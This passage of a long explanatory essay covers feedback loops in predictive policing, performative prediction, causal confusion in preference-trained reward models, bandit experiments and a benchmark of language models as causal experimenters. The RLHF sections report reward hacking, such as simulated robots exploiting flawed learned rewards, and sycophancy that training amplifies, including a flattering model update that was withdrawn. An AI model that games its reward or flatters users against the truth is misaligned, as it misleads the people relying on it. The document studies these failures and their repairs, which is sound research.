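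Their simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district, and the proportion of each colour represents that district's share of recorded crime. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

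The model makes this task easier than it would be in practice. The officer finds crimes at the true local rate, so neither prejudice nor carelessness affects the records. Even so, if the two districts have the same crime rate, the patrols generally don't settle at an even split. The final split depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on which crimes the officer happens to find early. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

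If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. District B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share will approach 100%. If b is B's current share of the balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11 b / (0.11 b + 0.10 (1 − b))

When a district receives 50% of the visits, it accounts for 52.4% of the crimes found, which is the right answer. But if it then receives 52.4% of the visits, it accounts for 54.8% of the crimes found. Its share of crimes found stays above its share of visits until both reach 100%. Every crime in the records really happened. The mistake is to count the crimes found in each district without dividing by the number of visits.

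Residents also report crimes, and in the model their reports don't depend on where the officer is. Reports keep arriving from a district that the officer rarely visits, so its share cannot fall to zero. This weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because the crimes the officer finds still inflate the figures for the most visited district.

Ensign and colleagues illustrate this with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in a 2016 simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program. In the two districts with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the simulated police learned only from crimes that officers found, every patrol ended up going to the first district. If residents' reports have equal weight, that district's share is about 60%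 under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive.

The error stays modest only if residents report crimes at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might not work if the reports are skewed.

The remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police ignore 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With the same crime rate λ in both districts, the average number of records they keep per day is then equal:

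- **District A:** 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ
- **District B:** 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ

Alternatively, they could keep every record but give it less weight the more often officers visit the district. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample. With the correction, the simulated urn settled close to the right split. PredPol's predictions remained noisy but also moved around the right split, and the correction didn't require changing the program.

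All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. The Oakland simulations started from real police records, but a computer generated the later crimes and patrols. The results show that PredPol's method can produce the loop, but not how strong the loop was in cities that bought the program. Real patrols may also deter crime, in which case officers would find less of it in the districts they visit most. A field test would need to follow patrols through several rounds of retraining and compare the police records with a measure that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of crime victims.

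### When retraining settles down

Repeated retraining has different effects in these examples. The radiotherapy model stops changing after one round, the patrols drift towards one district, and the heart attack model alternates between treating the high-risk group and treating nobody. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For instance, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

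Let θ stand for a model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) for its error on a case z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model. A model θ\* has *performative stability* if the average error

E<sub>z ~ D(θ\*)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

is lowest at θ = θ\*. In other words, no other model would do better on the data that θ\* itself helped to produce, so retraining gives back the same model. The radiotherapy model that predicts 80% and 20% is stable in this sense.

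In *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that stability is easy to check by training a new model on current data and seeing whether it beats the old one. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change the model. A better model might exist, but data collected under the current one generally can't show how another would perform once in use.

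An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how retraining reaches a stable point. Suppose a website has two equally common kinds of video. When predictions have no influence, visitors click on 60% of one kind and 40% of the other. But the site displays a video more prominently if it expects a click, so each point the prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the click rate by 0.3 points. If the site begins by predicting 50% for every video, it observes a 60% click rate for the more popular kind. It retrains and predicts 60%, which raises the rate to 63%. The next model predicts 63%, and the rate rises to 63.9%. The figures converge on 64.3%, where the prediction and the click rate agree.

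Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so, roughly, retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the video example, each round leaves 30% of the previous distance.

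They also show that retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails. Treatment thresholds commonly cause such a failure. When a patient's predicted risk moves from just above 20% to just below it, the clinic withdraws the drug entirely, so a tiny change in the model has a large effect on the data. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle in either medical example.

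Even when retraining does settle, the result may be bad. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where the only stable model is the worst one available. In a simplified version, the model is a single number θ between −10 and 10, and using it makes every data point equal to z = 0.75θ. The error, which can be negative and should be as low as possible, is

ℓ(z; θ) = ½θ² − θz

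Suppose a developer begins with θ = 10, which makes z = 7.5 and the error −25. No other model has a lower error on the data that its own use produces. But if z stayed at 7.5, θ = 7.5 would lower the error to −28.1, so the developer retrains. Using the new model moves z to 5.6, and the error is actually −14.1. The next round gives θ = 5.6 and an error of −7.9. Each retraining lowers the error on the existing data but raises it once the new model is in use, and θ approaches 0.

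Replacing z with 0.75θ in the formula gives a real error of −¼θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so the stable model is 25 units worse than the best one. If θ could go up to 100, it would be 2,500 units worse, and the gap has no upper limit. The condition for convergence holds throughout, since γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75.

This example is artificial. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the error can change with the data. When this bound is small, retraining ends up near the best model. In the example, the bound is 15, which is too large to be useful because every available model is within 10 of the stable one.

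In this theory, "best" also means only that the model has the lowest prediction error on the data it produces. In the video example, predicting 75% for the popular videos would reduce the site's average squared error, even though the click rate would then be only 67.5%. The exaggerated prediction reduces the error because it makes visitors behave more predictably. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning.

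The same thing happens in the radiotherapy example. With correct predictions for each group, the average squared error is 0.205 when the hospital treats everyone and 0.16 when it treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. The second error is lower because outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours are easier to predict when most of them die. Finding the model with the lowest error would not help these patients, because prediction error is the wrong measure of success.

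### Finding the missing comparison

To learn whether a system does good, an organisation has to compare the outcomes with and without it. Boeken and colleagues define the *deployment effect* as

E[Y | do(system in use)] − E[Y | do(system not in use)]

where Y is the outcome. For survival in the radiotherapy example, the effect is 50% − 65% = −15 percentage points. They define a *retraining effect* in the same way, by comparing a new version of the system with the current one. They prove that records of cases and outcomes from a period when the system was in use cannot determine either effect without further information or assumptions.

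The easiest source of further information is data from before the system was introduced. A hospital that kept its old records would see that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours had fallen from 50% to 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies or general trends may have changed at the same time. They think the best test is a randomised trial in which only some caregivers can use the model.

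Recording what people did in each case can also help. Suppose the doctors follow the model and leave 90% of patients with fast-growing tumours untreated, but give the other 10% radiotherapy. The hospital will record 20% survival among the untreated and 50% among the treated, or 23% overall. Boeken and colleagues suggest asking a doctor, before she sees the prediction, what she would do. If the answer is always radiotherapy, the hospital can estimate that 50% of these patients would survive without the system, which is 27 percentage points more than with it.

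The estimate is valid only if the system affects patients solely through their treatment and no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and survival. If the doctors had treated the 10% who looked strongest, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of radiotherapy. The kidney stone study had the same problem, and a record of each patient's general health might solve it here.

Treatment records would also have prevented the mistake in the heart attack example. Because its developers ignored the drug, the retrained model learned that the high-risk group had a 15% risk. If they had kept the old records and noted who received the drug, they could have trained it to predict a 40% risk without the drug and 15% with it. For the same reason, each record should include the model version in use and its prediction.

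The policing correction likewise requires a record of how often officers visited each district. But weighting cannot correct for a district they never visited, just as the hospital's new records could not show the benefit of radiotherapy if its doctors always followed the model. The organisation then needs older data, or it has to depart from the model's recommendations in some cases.

Organisations don't routinely collect this evidence. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020. The review found hardly any evaluations after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that monitoring guidance from American and European medicines regulators focused on predictive performance, the measure that improved in the radiotherapy example.

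### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, a legal category with stricter requirements. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. An online guide, *article 15 accuracy robustness and cybersecurity*, says high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment should also have measures to reduce or remove bias and to protect against harmful loops, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its later operation.

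The rule does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Under the earlier timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

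The rule on continued learning probably would not catch a case like the radiotherapy model. The model did its harm when the hospital first used it, before it had learned anything from the results. It would also have passed an AUC-based test of continuing accuracy.

The Act's requirement to monitor systems after they go on sale might do more. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says companies should report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead to a death. But someone first has to recognise that the system contributed to the death, and when a patient dies as the model predicted, nothing appears to have malfunctioned.

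## Why human approval can teach the wrong cause

Human raters can use their knowledge and values to reject harmful advice without waiting for a recorded outcome. A doctor, for example, would mark down advice telling an asthmatic with pneumonia to stay at home. RLHF relies on judgements like this, but the data usually record only which of two answers a rater preferred, not why.

### Length or quality?

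The formula given earlier for a rater's choice between two answers is known as the *Bradley-Terry model*. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable under this model, which means minimising

−Σ log σ( r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, y<sub>w</sub> is the answer the rater preferred, y<sub>l</sub> is the one the rater rejected, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), and the sum covers every comparison in the data.

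Suppose the score is a × quality + b × length, and in every comparison one answer is both one unit better and one unit longer than the other. Their scores then always differ by a + b. If raters choose the better, longer answer 88% of the time, training will make a + b equal to 2, but any a and b with that sum fit equally well. The table gives the predicted probability that a rater picks the better answer.

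| Weights | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 88% | 88% |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 88% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three reward models would do equally well on new comparisons from the same source. A million more such comparisons would determine a + b very precisely but leave a and b individually unknown. To separate them, raters would have to compare short good answers with long poor ones. Researchers use the term *causal confusion* for a learned system's reliance on a feature that accompanies the right answer but doesn't produce it.

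### High scores for failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated robots to study the problem. In their three main tasks, a jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and another had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known formula for the true reward, so a program did the rating instead of people.

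The researchers first trained a skilled robot for each task. They then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always, to get 324 attempts of differing quality. Comparing every pair gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a reward model on these preferences, trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
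|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| **Robot trained on the learned reward** | | | |
| Learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| True reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| Success rate | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| **Robot trained on the true reward** | | | |
| Learned reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success rate | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

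In every task, the reward model scored the worse robot higher. The robots had therefore succeeded at what they were trained to do, and the learned reward was wrong.

In most of the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favour a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and the reward model scored this above feeding. In the data for the reaching task, fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward. The robot folded its arm and spun it far faster than in any recorded attempt, so a small error in the reward added up to a very high score.

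More data helped the feeding robot much more than the reaching or scratching robots. The feeding robot succeeded 5.7% of the time with 780 comparisons, 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. The reaching robot improved only from 4% to 10%, and the scratching robot never got above 1.3%.

Tien and colleagues then changed the reward model's inputs. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, because the misleading feature in that task was the distance from spoon to mouth, which does matter. Removing information about the food cut the feeding robot's success rate to 4%, compared with 97% in a run that included it. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward could feed the person 99% of the time without information about the food, so that information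 was essential only for judging the attempts.

The researchers also simulated imperfect raters, who sometimes chose the worse attempt, gave less weight to the beginning of an attempt, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. The reward models still did well on test comparisons, but the robots performed much worse. One group of reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse robot performance than another group with 98.5%.

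These experiments used small networks and artificial preferences, but later work has found similar failures in other settings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes simple grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In attempts that end at the goal, still water coincides with success, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere. Standard preference learning made this kind of mistake in some runs but not others.

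Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used several kinds of reward model to train a language model to solve mathematics problems, then checked its final answers. With a reward model called InfoRM, the predicted reward and the real accuracy diverged sharply during training. The language model ended with 48.0% of its answers correct on the two main tests, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning. With a standard reward model, accuracy rose only slightly, to 67.8%.

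### Predicting preferences about new texts

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which ratings of some texts can predict preferences about others. They treat the prompt and the two answers like a treatment in a drug trial, and the rater's choice like the outcome. Let L(x; y, y′) be the choice a rater would make if shown prompt x with answers y and y′. The data contain this choice only for the texts the rater actually saw. To predict the others, one can assume:

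- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the rater would make about those texts.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** nothing unrecorded affects both the texts a rater sees and the choices the rater makes.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

so an association in the data tells us what would happen if we showed people those texts.

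No dataset could come close to covering every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with two other assumptions. Texts must affect raters only through a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and tone, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. A rating of one text then also applies to a new text with the same features. The example of length and quality violates the second assumption because raters never compare long poor answers with short good ones.

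Real data are seldom that extreme, but strong correlations still make reward models less accurate when the correlated qualities conflict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. The correlation between the two in the full dataset is 0.63. They simulated raters who gave following instructions three times as much weight as truthfulness, and trained each reward model on 15,000 of these raters' choices, giving it only the texts and the choices. As the correlation between the two qualities rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new comparisons fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. But on comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

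The reason is that only conflicts between the two qualities show clearly how raters weigh one against the other. If the differences between answers are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of comparisons with such a conflict is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% when ρ is 0 but only 14% when ρ is 0.9.

Confounding is a separate problem that arises when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer answers full of technical detail. A reward model could learn that specialised questions call for technical detail. A patient who asked about her own rare disease would then get an answer written for a doctor.

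To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used data Anthropic had collected from two groups of raters. One group mostly wrote ordinary requests and judged how helpful the answers were. The other wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. Other researchers had added artificial ratings so that every pair of answers had a judgement for both aims, helpfulness and harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim.

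Three reward models received each rater's aim as an input. The first was an ordinary network, and the second had a separate output for each aim. The third added an *adversary*, a network trained to predict the rater's aim from the reward model's internal representation of the text, while training adjusted that representation to make the prediction harder. The table gives the models' accuracy when the aim and the type of prompt did not match, for example when a model had to predict how a rater concerned with helpfulness would judge answers to a dangerous request.

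| Training prompts that matched the rater's aim | Ordinary | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs helped when the training data included some mismatched cases, but did slightly worse than the ordinary network when it included none. Training real reward models is harder, because developers usually don't know each rater's aim.

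Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore want developers to vary the data deliberately. A developer could assign prompts to raters at random, generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, and ask raters to explain their choices briefly. Their experiments support these proposals only indirectly. Random assignment would remove the confounding but not the differences between raters, so a reward model fitted to the average could still serve some groups badly.

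### A slight preference for agreement

In these experiments, the simulated preferences defined what counted as right, so the only possible failure was to misread them. Real people sometimes approve of false or harmful answers. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would train the language model to give such answers.

The best-known example is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and found that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April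 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. If training reaches its ideal result, the probability of answer y becomes

π<sub>β</sub>(y | x) = π<sub>base</sub>(y | x) e<sup>βr(x, y)</sup> / Z

where π<sub>base</sub> is the probability before this stage of training, β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

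Suppose a user states a false belief, and the language model initially agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then scores ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 points more than correction. After training, the probability that the model agrees is

0.3e<sup>0.2β</sup> / (0.3e<sup>0.2β</sup> + 0.7)

The rate of agreement is 34% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 10. With β = 10, a small majority among the raters has more than doubled the rate. If 55% of raters had preferred the *correction*, the same training would have cut agreement to about 5%.

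RLHF doesn't always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak training pressure, the direction of change depends on whether agreement or correction scores higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections have the higher average. The effect nearly disappears if the model almost never agreed with the user's false belief before RLHF. In their experiments, gaps between the scores were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would change.

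They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. The penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy. Someone has to identify which of the users' beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage agreement with true ones too.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Other repairs try to stop irrelevant features from affecting the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the score would stay the same if an irrelevant feature Z were different:

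r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had the value z. Checking this directly for length would require a 50-word version of a 100-word answer with nothing else changed, which is hard to produce.

Wang and colleagues instead group the answers by length and add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the training objective if the distribution of scores differs between groups. Their *unconditional* version compares all the answers in each group. The *conditional* version compares the answers that raters preferred separately from those they rejected.

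With a higher λ, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. Both versions also generally led to better language models than a standard reward model with a simple length penalty, judged by how often their answers beat the initial model's.

To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained language models with each reward model and generated 50 answers to each test prompt. With the standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%.

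The planted phrase appeared mostly in correct answers, which suggests why the conditional version did better. A perfect reward model that scored only correctness would give answers with the phrase a higher average score, and the unconditional penalty would penalize that difference. Among correct answers alone, the phrase makes no difference to correctness, so the conditional penalty would not penalize the perfect model.

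This is a weak test of sycophancy, however, because the user in the prompts suggests the correct answer but is unsure of it, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the method can break a verbal habit, but not that it makes a model more willing to contradict a user who is wrong. The method can also reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used it to stop a model from judging film reviews by their topic, the conditional version reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 58%.

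Developers have to name the irrelevant feature before they can use this method, and they may not think of every feature that a language model could exploit. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this problem with CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. An adversary is trained to predict the raters' choices from the other part, and training removes the information that makes those predictions possible. Other terms in the training objective limit the information in each part and ensure that the two together still describe the answer.

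CausalRM predicted preferences in open-ended dialogue slightly better than a standard reward model, with 72.3% accuracy against 70.6%. A language model trained with it solved 74.0% of the problems on the two main mathematics tests, against 67.8% with the standard reward model. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with answer length. Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred answers, and tested the reward models on data where it was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

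It is unclear why CausalRM resists the phrase, since the method keeps whatever predicts the raters' choices, and the phrase predicted them during training. Limiting the amount of information may account for much of the improvement, because InfoRM, which has such a limit but no second part, lost only 4.0 points. If length and quality always occurred together, no way of splitting the representation could show which one raters cared about.

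These methods also cannot rely on causality alone. If people prefer an answer *because* it agrees with them, agreement is a cause of their approval, and an accurate causal model will include it. Someone then has to decide that agreement is a bad reason to reward an answer. Fairness researchers face the same choice when they decide which causal paths from sex to getting a job are acceptable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge something like this in a footnote explaining that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true.

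### Which ratings help

More ratings of the same kind won't reliably solve either problem. If length and quality always go together, extra comparisons can't separate them. If 55% of raters prefer agreement, a hundred ratings might not reveal that preference, but ten thousand would, and the reward model would learn it more reliably. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset may even worsen the exploitation of such biases.

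Preference data can separate a better answer from a more agreeable one, although *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of it can. A developer can show raters a pleasant falsehood next to a blunt correction. If they choose the correction, the reward model gets evidence that accuracy matters more than agreement. If they choose the falsehood, the comparison has still separated the two, and the problem is that the raters approve of the wrong answer.

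Varied comparisons are a good way to keep a reward model from misreading why people approve. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, letting one prompt in five conflict with the rater's aim raised the accuracy of the model trained with an adversary from 53.5% to 61.3% on such prompts. Chen and colleagues chose the attempts that would be most informative for the reward model and placed each in a ranked list. This raised the average true reward from 8.7 to 17.7 in a grid world with lava, although they call the statistical evidence across their tasks not particularly strong.

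*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to add variety to the training data without asking people for more ratings. A language model rewrites answers to change an attribute that should matter, which gives new pairs with a known winner. The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If a reward model has learned to score answers higher for using bullet points, training on these ties teaches it to give bullet points no credit when the answer doesn't address the question.

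New comparisons help only if they reveal the right difference. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving the robot's latest attempts in each of 50 rounds. The reward model remained accurate on test comparisons, but the robot still performed badly.

Raters who approve of something false need better information or different instructions. Expert review worked in the pneumonia project, where doctors recognised that the asthma rule was dangerous. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* suggests that ratings may not distinguish dislike of an error from dislike of an uncomfortable answer. If so, developers could ask experts to rate accuracy separately from tone, so that a correction would not lose marks for being unwelcome.

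Written principles can also help by requiring raters to reject false answers, even ones they enjoyed reading. Okumura's 2026 work provides some evidence that written instructions can change causal judgements, since adding one sentence restored most of the caution that language models had lost when giving practical advice. However, Okumura gave that instruction to models in use and did not test it on human raters or in training.

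A principle against false claims also works only if the person applying it can recognise them. Doctors can reject advice that asthmatics with pneumonia stay at home because they know what hospital care does for these patients. If nobody had studied a drug's effects, doctors who approved advice to take it would be guessing, and asking more doctors would not tell the AI developer whether the drug worked.

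## When trial and error can replace a causal model

Doctors who approve of an untested drug are guessing, but they can find out whether it works by giving it to some patients, withholding it from others and counting how many in each group recover. This feedback can correct a false belief about the drug even if nobody learns how it works. The strongest case against the feedback premise is that a learner that varies its actions and sees the results can find the better action without a causal model.

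### What a coin toss does

Suppose a hospital tosses a coin for each kidney stone patient, with heads for open surgery (treatment A) and tails for keyhole surgery (treatment B). In the original records, most of A's patients had large stones. But the coin has nothing to do with the stones, so about 51% of the patients in each group will have small ones, the same share as among all the patients. In symbols, P(z | x) = P(z), where x is the treatment and z is the size of the stone. This removes the only difference between the ordinary conditional probability and the adjustment formula:

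P(success | A) = P(success | do(A))

The same holds for every other fact about the patients at the moment of the toss, such as their age and general health. Nobody has to record these facts or even think of them. The hospital could learn that A succeeds about 83% of the time and B about 78% without anyone suspecting that stone size matters.

The groups match only on average. With 350 patients in each, luck would typically move the difference between the two success rates by about three percentage points, so a trial of that size would leave real doubt about a five-point lead.

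A standard trial fixes the size of its groups in advance. A bandit algorithm instead uses early results to decide what to try next, and *successive elimination* is one of the simplest. Suppose a clinic has three wordings for a text message that reminds patients of their appointments, and it wants the one that gets the most replies. The program works as follows:

1. It sends each wording to the same number of patients, picking them at random.
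2. It calculates the share who replied to each wording. After n messages, the margin of error is about 1/√n.
3. It drops any wording that is at least two margins behind the best.
4. It repeats these steps until one wording is left.

Say the reply rates are 60%, 50% and 30%, and the results happen to match them. After 100 messages in each wording, the margin is 10 points, so the program drops the third wording, which is 30 points behind. The second is only 10 points behind and survives until each remaining wording has gone to 400 patients, when the margin has shrunk to 5 points. By then the program has sent 900 messages, only 100 of them in the worst wording. (A careful version uses wider margins, because repeated checks give luck more chances to mislead.)

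The program finds the right message without identifying why patients prefer it. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the program learns the effects of interventions by trying them.

### Language models as experimenters

The clinic's program starts with a short list of options, but someone investigating a fault also has to decide what to try. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tests whether language models can do this. Its 540 simulated production systems, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, each have a hidden causal model and a fault that has lowered the result that matters. The agent cannot see this result, only a reported one that usually tracks it. It can measure 26 signals and change about 25 controls. Some controls act on the cause of the fault, some only relieve its symptoms, and others do harm or nothing. The researchers assigned these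 roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day, but the best setting is about 26. Watering too rarely stops the plants from getting micronutrients and damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without fixing its cause. Soil moisture is correlated with yield only because both differ between batches of plants. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield by about half.

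The agent gets 15 experiments. In each one, it either records 400 units as they are or changes the controls on a fresh batch of 400. It then recommends a fix and explains the fault. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix a computer search found. Full success also requires a mostly correct explanation.

Twelve models tried the same 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra fully succeeded on 43% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The top three scores are averages over three runs. Sol's runs ranged from 22% to 43%, so its exact score is unreliable.

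A much simpler procedure was nearly as good at finding repairs. It measures one batch, ranks the controls by their correlation with the reported result, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. It repaired 51% of the 54 systems, compared with 53% for Astra, the best model. On all 540 systems, it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus 5.5 and 8.3% for a procedure that chose controls at random. The simpler procedure uses correlations only to decide what to test first, and the tests then expose many of the misleading ones. It explains faults poorly but can repair them without an explanation. Similarly, only 55% of the models' working fixes came with a correct causal account.

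The comparison slightly favours the procedure because it keeps all its data in memory. The models were given only their latest result and their own notes, though they could run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra its full history, it repaired 65% of the systems in a single run.

Some kinds of fault were much harder than others. The table gives the percentage of systems repaired for six of the nine kinds.

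| What makes the fault difficult | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported result but not the real one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Only one control can reach the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes both need a fix | 2 | 6 | 0 |
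| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The Opus figures come from 60 systems of each kind. The Astra and Sol figures come from 18 attempts at each kind, so 6% is a single success.

The last row matters most for ethics, because a treatment's average benefit can hide harm to one group. But it doesn't show that the models never found the subgroups, because these systems also had a second cause that needed its own fix. Three times, Opus 5.5 worked out exactly whom to treat but left out the fix for the other cause. Much of the difficulty may come from having to find two fixes with 15 experiments.

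In a second set of tasks, Chen and colleagues told the agent what to find out and gave it four turns to collect data and answer. The best models did well, with Opus 5.5 reaching 94% on the main questions. The hardest decisions had to improve one outcome without harming a protected one. In one, a screening programme had to detect disorders earlier without adding to the burden of false positives. The right answer was a wider panel of tests, which raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left the burden about the same. Across all 17 models tested on these tasks, agents got 45% to 55% of such decisions right, depending on how the agent worked, compared with 71% to 86% of the other kinds of decision.

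The data could have supported better answers. A program that used successive elimination got 98% of all decisions right when each query returned 10,000 cases. The question specified which outcome to protect, but an agent on a real ward might have to work that out itself.

### Experiments that only ask questions

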